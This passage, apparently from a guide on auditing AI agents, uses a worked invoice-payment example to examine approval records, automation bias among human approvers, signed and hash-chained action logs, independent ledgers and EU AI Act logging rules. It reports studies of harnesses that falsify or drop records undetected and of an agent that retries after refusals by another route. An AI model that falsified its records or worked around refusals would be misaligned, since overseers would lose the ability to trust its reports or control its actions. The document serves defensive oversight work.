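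An attested record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 responses hit the measuring tool's size limit exactly. A hash of a truncated response would be correct, but it would be evidence only of the part the tool read. They therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the tester excluded and why. The invoice company could attest 20 batches and hand over only the clean one, and every signature in it would be valid. The assessor can prevent this by choosing the invoices after the company commits to a system version, and requiring the results for that batch.

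Hardware attestation also covers only what runs inside the hardware. The company can attest its harness, its scoring code and the requests it sends to the model, but the model runs on the vendor's servers. Unless the vendor provides its own attestation, the assessor has to trust the vendor about which model produced the responses.

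## Approval records: did a person decide, and on what

A good test record shows the invoice company how its agent behaved, but a person still has to decide whether that behavior is good enough. The evidence file should therefore record the decision to deploy the agent and each of the quarter's 900 decisions to approve a large payment. Even if every decision has a signature or a click, an assessor can't tell from that alone whether anyone thought about it.

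### The launch sign-off

Version 13 of the invoice agent went live on 19 June. Suppose the evidence file holds a form with the words "approved for production" above the finance director's signature. The form would look the same if the director had read nothing, and people do sign without reading, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod. A more useful record might look like this:

| What the record needs | Entry for version 13 | How the assessor can check it |
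|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | The head of internal audit, who may stop any launch | Whether anyone in that role has stopped or delayed one |
| What they saw | The system description, threat model and full test record, with version numbers | Whether those versions existed on the day |
| Which risks they accepted | A loss of up to 50,000 euros to a forger | Whether the threat model gives the same figure |
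| What they demanded | A cap on what the agent can pay each supplier without approval | The payment software's settings on 19 June |
| When they decided | 12 June | The release log, and a copy of the form outside the finance team |

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that a reviewer needs enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. Authority is the hardest to judge from documents. The finance director would find a refusal embarrassing because he or she had promised customers a safe agent. The head of internal audit is a better reviewer if a refusal would have stopped the release. Past refusals are good evidence of that, although a company that drops bad plans early may have none to show. Time is easier to check. If the document system shows that the signer opened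 a 200-page file at 16:50 and signed at 16:58, the assessor can ask what the signer read.

A sign-off covers only what the signer saw. The system description omitted the agent's permission to edit the supplier register, so the head of internal audit never accepted that risk, and the company can't cite the signature as evidence of acceptance.

A demand by the signer that changed the system is some of the best evidence that they engaged with the decision. The date of the signature matters because signing on 25 June, after the launch, would show only that someone accepted it.

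### Why a click is weak evidence

Many agents ask for approval of single payments in their own interface. The approver sees a short summary and a button, and the harness then writes "approved by M. Novak" in its log. A faulty harness could log an approval that nobody gave. It could also show the approver one account number and send the bank another.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft on agent identity doesn't accept such clicks as permission. According to the July text from the IETF (2026), confirmations that an agent collects during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Each one must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. For the invoice agent, this could work as follows:

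1. The agent asks the server for permission to pay 8,000 euros to a named supplier's account for invoice 2207.
2. The server sends those details to the approver's phone, outside the agent's interface.
3. The approver signs in and accepts or refuses.
4. The server records the decision and, if the approver accepted, issues a grant for that account, amount and invoice.
5. The payment software compares the grant with the payment order and refuses the order if anything differs.

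If a forged invoice changes the account number after the third step, the payment fails. The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) also describes "transaction tokens", short-lived permissions that software can't reuse with a different amount. The draft leaves some of the design open, including how to ask a person for confirmation mid-task. A working group has since replaced this July text with its own version.

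The assessor should also check how the agent got each grant. Under the draft, a person can approve a grant, or the agent can obtain one with its own credentials. Both kinds might appear in the server's log, but only the first is evidence that a person approved anything.

### The authorization condition

Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the payee and the amount. According to Zhao, independent records must show such an approval for every action to support the claim that all of them met the policy.

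If only the harness recorded an approval, the independent records can't show whether anyone gave it. An approval that the server recorded without the account number isn't enough either, because the manager may have approved a payment to someone else. If even one of the 900 payments has a gap like this, the records don't support the claim.

The wrong person can approve an action even when the condition is met. Zhao assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder, but a manager on holiday may have given an assistant the password. The IETF draft recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys, which replace the password with a key on the person's device.

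A valid approval can also go out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes approvals that work only once and lapse if the relevant facts change. In its example, someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, so the approval no longer authorizes the payment.

The log should also keep refusals, since an agent may try again after one. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and watched the agent continue another way. If the invoice agent resubmitted a refused payment until a tired manager accepted it, the assessor would need to see every attempt.

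### Whether approvers check

Even a perfect grant doesn't show whether the approver looked at the invoice. Approval rates for coding agents, whose users may approve commands all day, give reason to doubt that approvers look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because approving 97% of commands would be correct if 97% were harmless.

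In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. But the low refusal rate fits other research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contrary information.

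*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this tendency to defer to automation appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A finance manager who answers personally for losses may therefore be less prone to it than a paid tester.

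The effect of the interface is easier to study. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them on bad requests. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send a file built from raw invoice rows, but the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

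| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

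The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Still, the overall pattern suggests that approvers catch more bad requests when they see more, though they also take longer and wrongly refuse a few requests. An approval record should therefore include what was on the approver's screen. Even with the best display, approvers let through about a quarter of the bad requests.

Approvers' own accounts of how carefully they check are weak evidence for a third party. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

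### When software gives the approval

An entry marked "approved" may not mean that a person approved the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode, introduced in March, in which software reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The mode became generally available in July, and Anthropic announced that it would be the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. Many users had already stopped approving each command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval.

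Software may be a better reviewer than a person. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, compared with the testers' 13.6%. An earlier version did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but treated "approval-shaped evidence", such as consent to a similar action, as consent to this one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

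The invoice company could reasonably add such a check before requests reach a manager. But if the software alone approves a payment, it is false to claim that a person did, however good the software is. Each log entry should therefore state whether a person approved the payment, a standing rule allowed it, or software decided.

### Four seconds, and twelve out of twenty

The invoice company has a grant for each of its 900 large payments from April to June. The server's log shows a median of four seconds between opening a request and approving it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description took about four times as long and still approved more than half of the bad requests.

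The median gives reason to suspect that the approver wasn't checking, but it isn't proof, because the approver may have read the invoices in the mail archive before opening the requests. The assessor can look for signs of this, such as when the approver's account opened each invoice. It would also help to know whether unusual payments took longer to approve. It would be reassuring if the approver spent two seconds on the monthly rent and two minutes on a new supplier, but not if every approval took four seconds.

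A better test is to send the approver some bad requests. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* suggests planting prohibited proposals in controlled evaluations and measuring how often reviewers correctly reject them and how long they take. In July, the IT department sets the payment software to discard 20 bad requests, so no money can leave even if the approver accepts them. The assessor then adds them to the approver's usual 300 without warning, and the approver stops 12 of the 20.

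The approver caught 12 of the 20 bad requests, which shows that the approver does check some requests but can miss a bad one. The catch rate is 60%, but with only 20 requests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true rate is 60% and three of a forger's bad requests reach the approver, the chance that the approver stops all three is about 22%. To support a claim that the approver misses at most 5% of such requests, the assessor would need to test about 60 of them and find no misses.

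The average may also hide which details the approver checks. Suppose 12 of the requests had a wrong amount and 8 had a wrong account number, and the approver stopped 11 of the wrong amounts but only 1 of the wrong account numbers. This approver compares amounts and hardly looks at accounts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. If the seven wrong accounts that the approver missed weren't in the supplier register, the payment software would block those payments, leaving one bad payment out of 20. This works only if the agent can't edit the register.

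The assessor should also count how many genuine requests the approver refused, since someone who refused everything would have stopped all 20. The 60% figure may also be too high. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted defects can overstate how many real ones reviewers find. It also mentions research on the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. One request in 16 was bad during the test, and real forgeries are probably much rarer.

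The eight bad approvals are consistent with the claim that a person approved every large payment, because a person approved those too. But they weaken the safety case, which relies on approval to stop false large invoices and lists careless clicking as a possible defeater. The company now has evidence for that defeater and has to answer it.

### What Article 14 asks of the approver

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations isn't evidence of either. Article 14, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, probably doesn't apply to the invoice agent.

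Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the Act expects overseers to be able to intervene and override the system's output. They object that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically meet such demands at each decision. An assessor can learn more about this than the approval log shows. Training records show that someone told the approvers about automation bias. Recorded refusals show that the approvers can stop an action, and a test with planted requests that they should refuse shows how often they notice the problem. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight needs, so the company should repeat the test.

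### Each payment or a defined batch

A company that learns of a 60% catch rate may require more approvals, which could make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets 500 requests a day may stop fewer bad actions than one who gets five, because people tire. Zhao makes a similar argument for letting a person approve a defined batch in advance. The assessor can still check such an approval if it lists what it covers.

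An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason for caution about deciding in advance. In it, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven, compared with about 40% for people who first set standing rules for categories such as spending money.

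The rules themselves let few unrequested actions through. Participants set 81% of the rules to "ask", which sent each decision back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The experiment can't show why they approved more, and a rule about "spending money" is also much looser than a list of payees and amounts. Yan's results are therefore a warning against vague rules more than against batches.

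The invoice company's 900 approvals a quarter come to about 14 per working day. Most of them probably go to familiar suppliers for expected amounts. The server could list these each day with their account, amount and invoice number, and the approver could issue one grant for the whole list. Any payment that differed from the list would fail. The approver would decide separately on payments to new suppliers, recently changed accounts and unusual amounts.

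At four seconds each, all 900 decisions would take one hour. The same hour would allow 90 seconds for each of 40 unusual payments, though the daily lists would also take some time. The approver could still miss a false invoice among 13 genuine ones, so the assessor should plant bad requests in the lists too. The payment software should decide which payments count as routine, because someone could forge an invoice that persuades the agent to list it as routine.

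## Action logs: what a signature proves and what it leaves out

A person approved each of the invoice company's 900 large payments, but the agent made the other 5,100 on its own. The company's main record of those 5,100 is the action log, which the harness writes as the agent works. The company describes this log as "complete and tamper-proof". Cryptography can provide good evidence that nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it, but it can't show that the log is complete. To check that, the assessor needs a record kept by another party, such as the bank.

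### The fields a log needs

Nian and colleagues score the detail of log entries separately from their presence, because a shallow log can list every action. An entry in the invoice agent's log might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What the assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number and time | 4,117; 14 May, 10:02:14 | Put actions in order and spot a missing number |
| Deployment version | Version 12 | Find the matching system description and tests |
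| Source of the task | Invoice 2207, received by email | Trace the payment back to a document |
| Tool and full arguments | Pay 8,000 euros to a named account | Compare the payee and amount with the bank's record |
| Policy decision | Allowed under grant 5531 | Look up the approval on the authorization server |
| Result | Accepted by the bank | Separate payments from failed attempts |
| Shared identifier | A reference that the bank also records | Match the two records without guessing |

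The log should mark steps the agent skipped for a good reason, as well as blocked and repeated attempts. If a log contains no approval for a payment of 640 euros, either the payment didn't need one or the harness failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase could resolve this ambiguity. The invoice agent's harness could write "no approval needed".

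Sequence numbers help the assessor find deleted entries. If the log goes from 4,117 to 4,119, entry 4,118 is missing. But a payment that never received a number leaves no gap.

### Protecting entries after the harness writes them

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. However, someone with administrator rights can turn it off or replace the whole file.

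A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. The harness computes a hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the amount in entry 3,000 of a 6,000-entry log, the hash of that entry and the 3,000 hashes after it no longer match. But a person who controls the whole file can recompute all of them in well under a second, so a hash chain alone only catches careless editing.

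Digital signatures make it harder to alter an action log undetected. The harness signs entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. An outsider who edits the log can't sign the new version without the secret key. But the company usually holds that key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again, and the new signatures would be valid.

A Merkle tree arranges the same hashes in a way that makes single entries cheap to check. Software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, called the root, remains. To prove that one payment is in the log, the company supplies the entry and the neighboring hash at each level, and the assessor recomputes the root. With 6,000 entries, the levels shrink as follows:

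6,000 → 3,000 → 1,500 → 750 → 375 → 188 → 94 → 47 → 24 → 12 → 6 → 3 → 2 → 1

With 13 steps, the proof needs at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. In a plain hash chain, a proof for an early entry would need the hashes of nearly 6,000 later entries. A similar short proof can show that June's tree still contains all of May's entries unchanged.

To stop the company from rewriting its log, someone outside the company has to hold a checkpoint, a copy of the root at a given time. The invoice company could send the day's root to its insurer every evening. The insurer can't read any payments from it. If the company changes a May entry in July, the recomputed root for that day in May won't match the insurer's copy. The company can still rewrite anything the harness has logged since the last checkpoint, so frequent checkpoints are better. The assessor should get the checkpoints directly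 from the insurer, because the company could otherwise keep two versions of its log and show one to the insurer and the other to the assessor.

Ghanem and Al-Bander rate evidence from 0 to 3, giving a 1 to logs that the provider controls and a 2 to records with signatures and outside witnesses. Nian and colleagues rank logs from unprotected through append-only and hash-chained to signed, and give any signed log the top level. The first scale suits an assessor better because it considers who controls the log, and the company under examination is often the one that signs.

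### Why an unlogged payment leaves no trace

Suppose the invoice company has all of these protections and the harness logs 5,996 payments. If the agent makes one more payment that the harness never logs, the harness still chains and signs the same 5,996 entries, the insurer receives the same checkpoints, and every check passes.

Zhao uses the earlier argument about two histories with identical records to prove that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't establish that a log is complete. A stronger signature or a more frequent checkpoint wouldn't help, because software computes both from the entries, which are the same in the two histories.

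Secure hardware could show which program wrote the log. If the assessor had inspected that program and found that it logs every payment before sending it, the log would be real evidence about payments made through that program. It still wouldn't cover payments that a different program made using the agent's bank login.

Real software can also log payments that never happened, so a log entry alone doesn't establish that a payment took place.

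### Twenty-eight falsified runs

Coding agents provide the best evidence on how these problems arise in practice. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record of the agent's run that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the same software wrote the log. The other thirteen kept no such log.

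A language model examined the frameworks and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another vendor gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. People checked some of the first model's verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26 of 33. That was just short of the researchers' 80% standard, so the researchers drew no conclusions about those properties. The sample didn't include the verdicts on outside checking, so those have less human confirmation than a reader might want.

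The researchers then added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made the harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Records can also lose content even if nobody tampers with them. The harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar problem, 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had incomplete records. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

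The same fault in the invoice agent would be hard to find from the bank's list. If the model asked to pay three forged invoices at once and the harness refused, the bank would have no payment to list. The company would lose its only warning that the forgeries had fooled the model.

### How often readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a false log can be spotted by reading it carefully. They used 115 records from coding tasks, each in an original version and a copy with one entry removed, changed or added. Three language models and a panel of 20 people read one version at a time, with three people assigned to each copy.

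| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also raised false alarms on two in five originals. Claude's alarms were more informative. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds of an alteration by about ten. When Claude raises no alarm, the odds fall only by about half, because it missed 51% of the altered copies. The lack of an alarm from the panel is even weaker evidence that a copy is unaltered.

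These rates apply to careful alterations. Before using the alterations, the team checked that a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copies even with the originals beside them. Readers would probably catch clumsy alterations more often.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether the aider records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and DeepSeek doubted 8. But Claude also doubted 5 of 13 honest records and DeepSeek 11 of 14, so neither model could tell the two apart. Both models flagged added sentences more often, Claude in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the false sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

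With the full logs, the three models still correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the finished code. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words. An assessor who uses a language model to summarize a log should therefore check separately who wrote each passage the model cites.

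### A ledger outside the harness

A harness can leave events out of its own record, but it still has to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues used their own software to record both. It kept a ledger of every message between harness and model, every program started and every file changed. The harness couldn't write to this ledger, and in the main test it could reach the model only through the recording software.

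A program then compared the two accounts. It treated anything in the ledger but not in the harness's record as an omission, and anything in the record but not in the ledger as an invention or a change. This comparison found the falsehood in all 28 falsified aider runs.

The fairest test used GPT-5.5 and three harnesses, with the comparison rules fixed before any run. The program reported 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed content flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped calls from those records.

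An earlier test gave less clear-cut results. The program found 109 of 115 alterations in records from all five harnesses, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms came from a tool's final output, which harnesses never send back to the model. Only one remained after the researchers had seen the records and added more exemptions. A company that sets up such a comparison should expect to adjust its rules on old records first, then stop changing them before the period the assessor will examine.

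To test the check against an attacker who knows the rules, the researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get false entries past the check. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. A stricter rule, which let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness. The invoice company needs the same rule, because otherwise two log entries could match the same bank payment.

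The hardest case was a harness that gave the model the same false result it wrote in its record. In one experiment, software changed a failed test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The ledger of messages also contained the false result, but the ledger of programs had independently recorded the failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A copy of the conversation with the model is therefore not enough. The second writer should also record the effects of the agent's actions, as a bank does.

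The ledger can't verify the instructions that the harness itself writes, and for a tool's final output it records only whether the program succeeded or failed. Whoever runs the system also owns the ledger, so the researchers checked that nobody had rewritten it by retrieving the model vendor's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched exactly. A company whose vendor keeps no such copies couldn't repeat that check.

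All the runs were coding tasks of seven minutes or less, and one team operated them, so the detection rates may not carry over to a payment agent that runs for months. The hash chain's weakness applies there too, because it follows from Zhao's proof and doesn't depend on the task.

### Second writers for the invoice agent

Zhao proposes that every deployment name a second writer for each class of consequential action and compare the two records routinely. The invoice company already deals with several candidates:

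| Action | Second writer | What its record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | The bank | The invoice behind the payment, and any account at another bank |
| Sending email | The mail gateway | Messages sent through an outside service |
| Getting an approval | The authorization server | Whether the approver read the invoice |
| Changing the supplier register | The register's own history | Changes made directly in the database underneath |
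| Asking the model what to do | The model vendor | What the harness did with the answer |

The bank's records are the strongest of these because they are kept outside the company. The company's IT department runs the mail gateway and the register, as well as the authorization server, so the gateway and register records are independent of the agent but not of the company.

A second writer helps show that the log covers the agent's actions only if the agent can't bypass it. Dai and colleagues enforced this by confining each run to a network with one exit. The company could similarly block the agent's server from contacting anything except the bank, the model vendor and a few internal systems. The assessor can then test the block by trying to reach another address from that server.

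### 5,996 entries and 6,000 payments

In July, the assessor checks the invoice company's claim that its agent logs every payment it makes. The signatures on the log for April to June are valid, the hash chain is unbroken, and the insurer's checkpoints match. But the log lists 5,996 payments, while the list the assessor got directly from the bank has 6,000 from the agent's login.

The assessor uses the shared identifier to match log entries to bank payments one by one, because comparing totals could hide errors. A log with ten missing payments and six invented ones would also be four short. Every log entry matches a bank payment, but four bank payments, all below 5,000 euros, are missing from the log. They don't affect the claim about approvals for large payments, because that claim depends on the bank's list and the server's log of grants.

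Several explanations are possible. The harness might have logged a payment just before the quarter began, and the bank carried it out afterwards. The harness might have crashed between sending an order and saving the entry. The bank's reply might have timed out, so the agent tried again and the harness logged only one of the two payments. An employee or another program might have used the agent's login. Someone might have deleted the entries before that evening's checkpoint.

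The assessor can't distinguish between these using only the log and the bank's list. The claim is undecidable, like the fourth email in Zhao's State E, until the assessor knows that the agent made at least one of the unlogged payments. To find out, the assessor asks the bank which computer sent each order and asks the model vendor for its copies of the agent's calls.

| Payment missing from the log | What the other records show | Finding |
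|---|---|---|
| 3,200 euros, 1 April | The harness logged it at 23:58 on 31 March | Logged, in the previous quarter's file |
| 1,150 euros, 6 May | The agent's server sent the same order twice, 40 seconds apart, after a timeout | The agent paid twice and the harness logged one payment |
| 640 euros, 20 May | The order came from a laptop in the finance office | A person used the agent's login |
| 4,900 euros, 11 June | The order came from the agent's server, but the model never asked for it | Unexplained |

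The second payment of 1,150 euros contradicts the claim, because the agent made it and the log doesn't contain it. The payment of 640 euros is outside the claim, but it shows that the agent's login isn't reserved for the agent, which weakens every other finding that relies on that login. The payment of 4,900 euros is the most worrying, because it is just below the approval threshold and another program on the server may have made it. The assessor should ask for the server's own record of the programs that ran that day.

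Excluding the employee's payment, the agent's server sent 5,999 orders, and the logs for the two quarters contain 5,997 of them, or 99.97%. Despite this high coverage, the logs omit a double payment and a possible fraud. Crashes, timeouts and unauthorized programs can make a harness lose log entries and can also cause financial losses, so an assessor shouldn't assume that missing entries resemble the rest.

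The matching totals of 6,000 invoices and 6,000 payments are also misleading. The company paid one invoice twice, so at least one other must have gone unpaid.

The company could prevent some of this by having the harness save one entry before it sends an order and another after the bank replies. A crash or timeout would then still leave the first entry. The company could also compare the log with the bank's list every morning, which would have revealed the double payment on 7 May.

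### Intact but partial records

A log can also lose entries when someone copies it. Suppose the company's export tool stops after 5,000 rows and then signs the file. The signature is valid and the entries are genuine, but the file covers only the first 5,000 payments and looks like a record of the whole quarter. This is the same problem as the truncated web responses in the survey that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite. In that survey, 294 of the 298 pages whose contents changed between visits kept exactly the same length, so file size is a poor check.

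Their remedy, a declared scope, works for logs too. For the invoice agent's log it might read:

| Question | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Did the recording finish? | Yes, the export ended at the last entry for 30 June |
| What does it cover? | Orders that the harness sent through its payment tool from 1 April |
| What does it exclude, and why? | Orders that the bank rejected, because the harness doesn't save them |

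The assessor can see from this declaration that the log doesn't cover payments by other programs. The assessor can also see that the company chose poorly in leaving out rejected orders, which may be the first sign of a forgery. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule, a record without a declared scope can support conclusions only about the part that was observed. Because the company writes the declaration, the assessor still has to check it against the bank's list.

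According to its documentation, Bernstein, a tool that packages logs for the EU AI Act, bundles the logs for each set period and gives each bundle its own hash. The operator maintains an index of the bundles, and the documentation describes this index as the only thing that shows continuity over the system's lifetime. An assessor can check that the dates in the index leave no gaps, but a bundle for May could have a valid hash and still lack half of May's payments.

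### Cost, privacy and retention

Signed logging adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, the whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds. By comparison, a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The median delay would add about 50 seconds a quarter across 6,000 payments. False alarms may be a bigger burden than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and at that rate staff would have to deal with about 72 of the 6,000 payments.

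Aegis doesn't necessarily provide an independent record. If the finance team runs it on the agent's server, its log is still the company's own account. The log also omits anything that doesn't pass through Aegis.

The main burden of an outside ledger is storage. The ledger in *Hearsay* needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and was 2.78 times their size as the researchers stored it. The invoice company needs almost no extra storage for its most important second record, because the bank already keeps one.

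Privacy is a more serious constraint. A log with full arguments contains suppliers' account numbers, and a log of everything the model read contains their invoices. Zhao advises limiting the second record to the fields the decision rule needs, and restricting who can see it and for how long. The company can keep the invoices in a separate archive and put only their hashes in the log. A plain hash doesn't hide something as short as an account number, because anyone can hash every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this. With a Merkle proof, the company can also prove to one supplier that a payment is in the log without revealing the other payments.

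If a company builds the chain from hashes of the log entries, it can later delete the entry for a payment and keep only the hash. The rest of the chain will still verify, but nobody can check that payment against policy.

The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers' logs also applies to providers of high-risk systems. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must also keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months would be short for the invoice company. At the start of October, it could delete the entry for a payment made on 1 April, but the supplier might not dispute that payment until it closes its accounts in December. The company should keep its logs for as long as someone could reasonably question a payment, and at least until the assessor has finished.

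### Article 12 and the logging standards

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes that logs must serve under Article 12: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and monitoring the system in operation. A harness's own log could serve all three when it works properly, and none of them requires a record that someone else writes.

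*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. These logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was responsible for what, or because nobody exercised oversight. Regulators may not accept this interpretation of the law. But the invoice agent's log does have this gap, since it would contain every payment but no sign that the approver had stopped reading the requests.

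Standards should eventually fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Voting on an earlier draft closed in February, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and Zhao still listed it at that stage in September.

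The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and aims to cover Article 12. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, storage and retention, log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy. It mainly addresses organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service, but it also covers events that help deployers monitor a system. By late September its official status was "Under Approval".

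A final European standard would have legal weight. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the Act presumes a high-risk system compliant if it follows harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development. Outsiders have had trouble following the work. Zhao had no access to the text of either logging standard, and in November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

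Until the standards are final, the invoice company can choose its log fields by starting from its claims and including whatever each decision rule needs. When the final texts appear, an assessor should check whether they require comparing the system's log with a record from another writer. Without that requirement, a company could follow both standards and still have a log that no outsider can check.

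## Incident records and outside investigation

The invoice company also keeps an incident register, a list of the times the agent or its controls went wrong. The entry for April to June is "no incidents", but the assessor has already found a double payment, an employee using the agent's login, and an unexplained payment of 4,900 euros from the agent's server. Nobody at the company had noticed these incidents, so the entry was mistaken rather than dishonest.

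An accurate register would be some of the best evidence in the file, because a reviewer could use it to check the threat model and the safety case against what happened. The double payment is evidence against both. The threat model has no entry for an order that the agent sends twice after a timeout, and nobody stopped the payment because the fault went unnoticed for more than two months. It cost only 1,150 euros, but a larger double payment might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

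### What an empty register is worth

An empty register is evidence of safety only if the company would have noticed an incident. Suppose an unsafe deployment has five incidents a quarter on average, arriving at random, and a safe one has none. If the company notices each incident with probability d, the chance that an unsafe deployment's register stays empty is

P(empty if unsafe) = e^(−5d)

That chance is 61% if the company notices one incident in ten, and 1.8% if it notices eight in ten. An assessor who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the deployment is unsafe would end with odds of about 1 to 7 in the first case and 1 to 218 in the second, after reading the same record.

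The file should therefore show how the company would find out about an incident, both from automatic alerts and from people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. At the invoice company, the people most likely to notice a problem are unpaid suppliers and the clerk who answers their emails. If the clerk can't enter complaints in the register, the assessor should search the clerk's mailbox for them.

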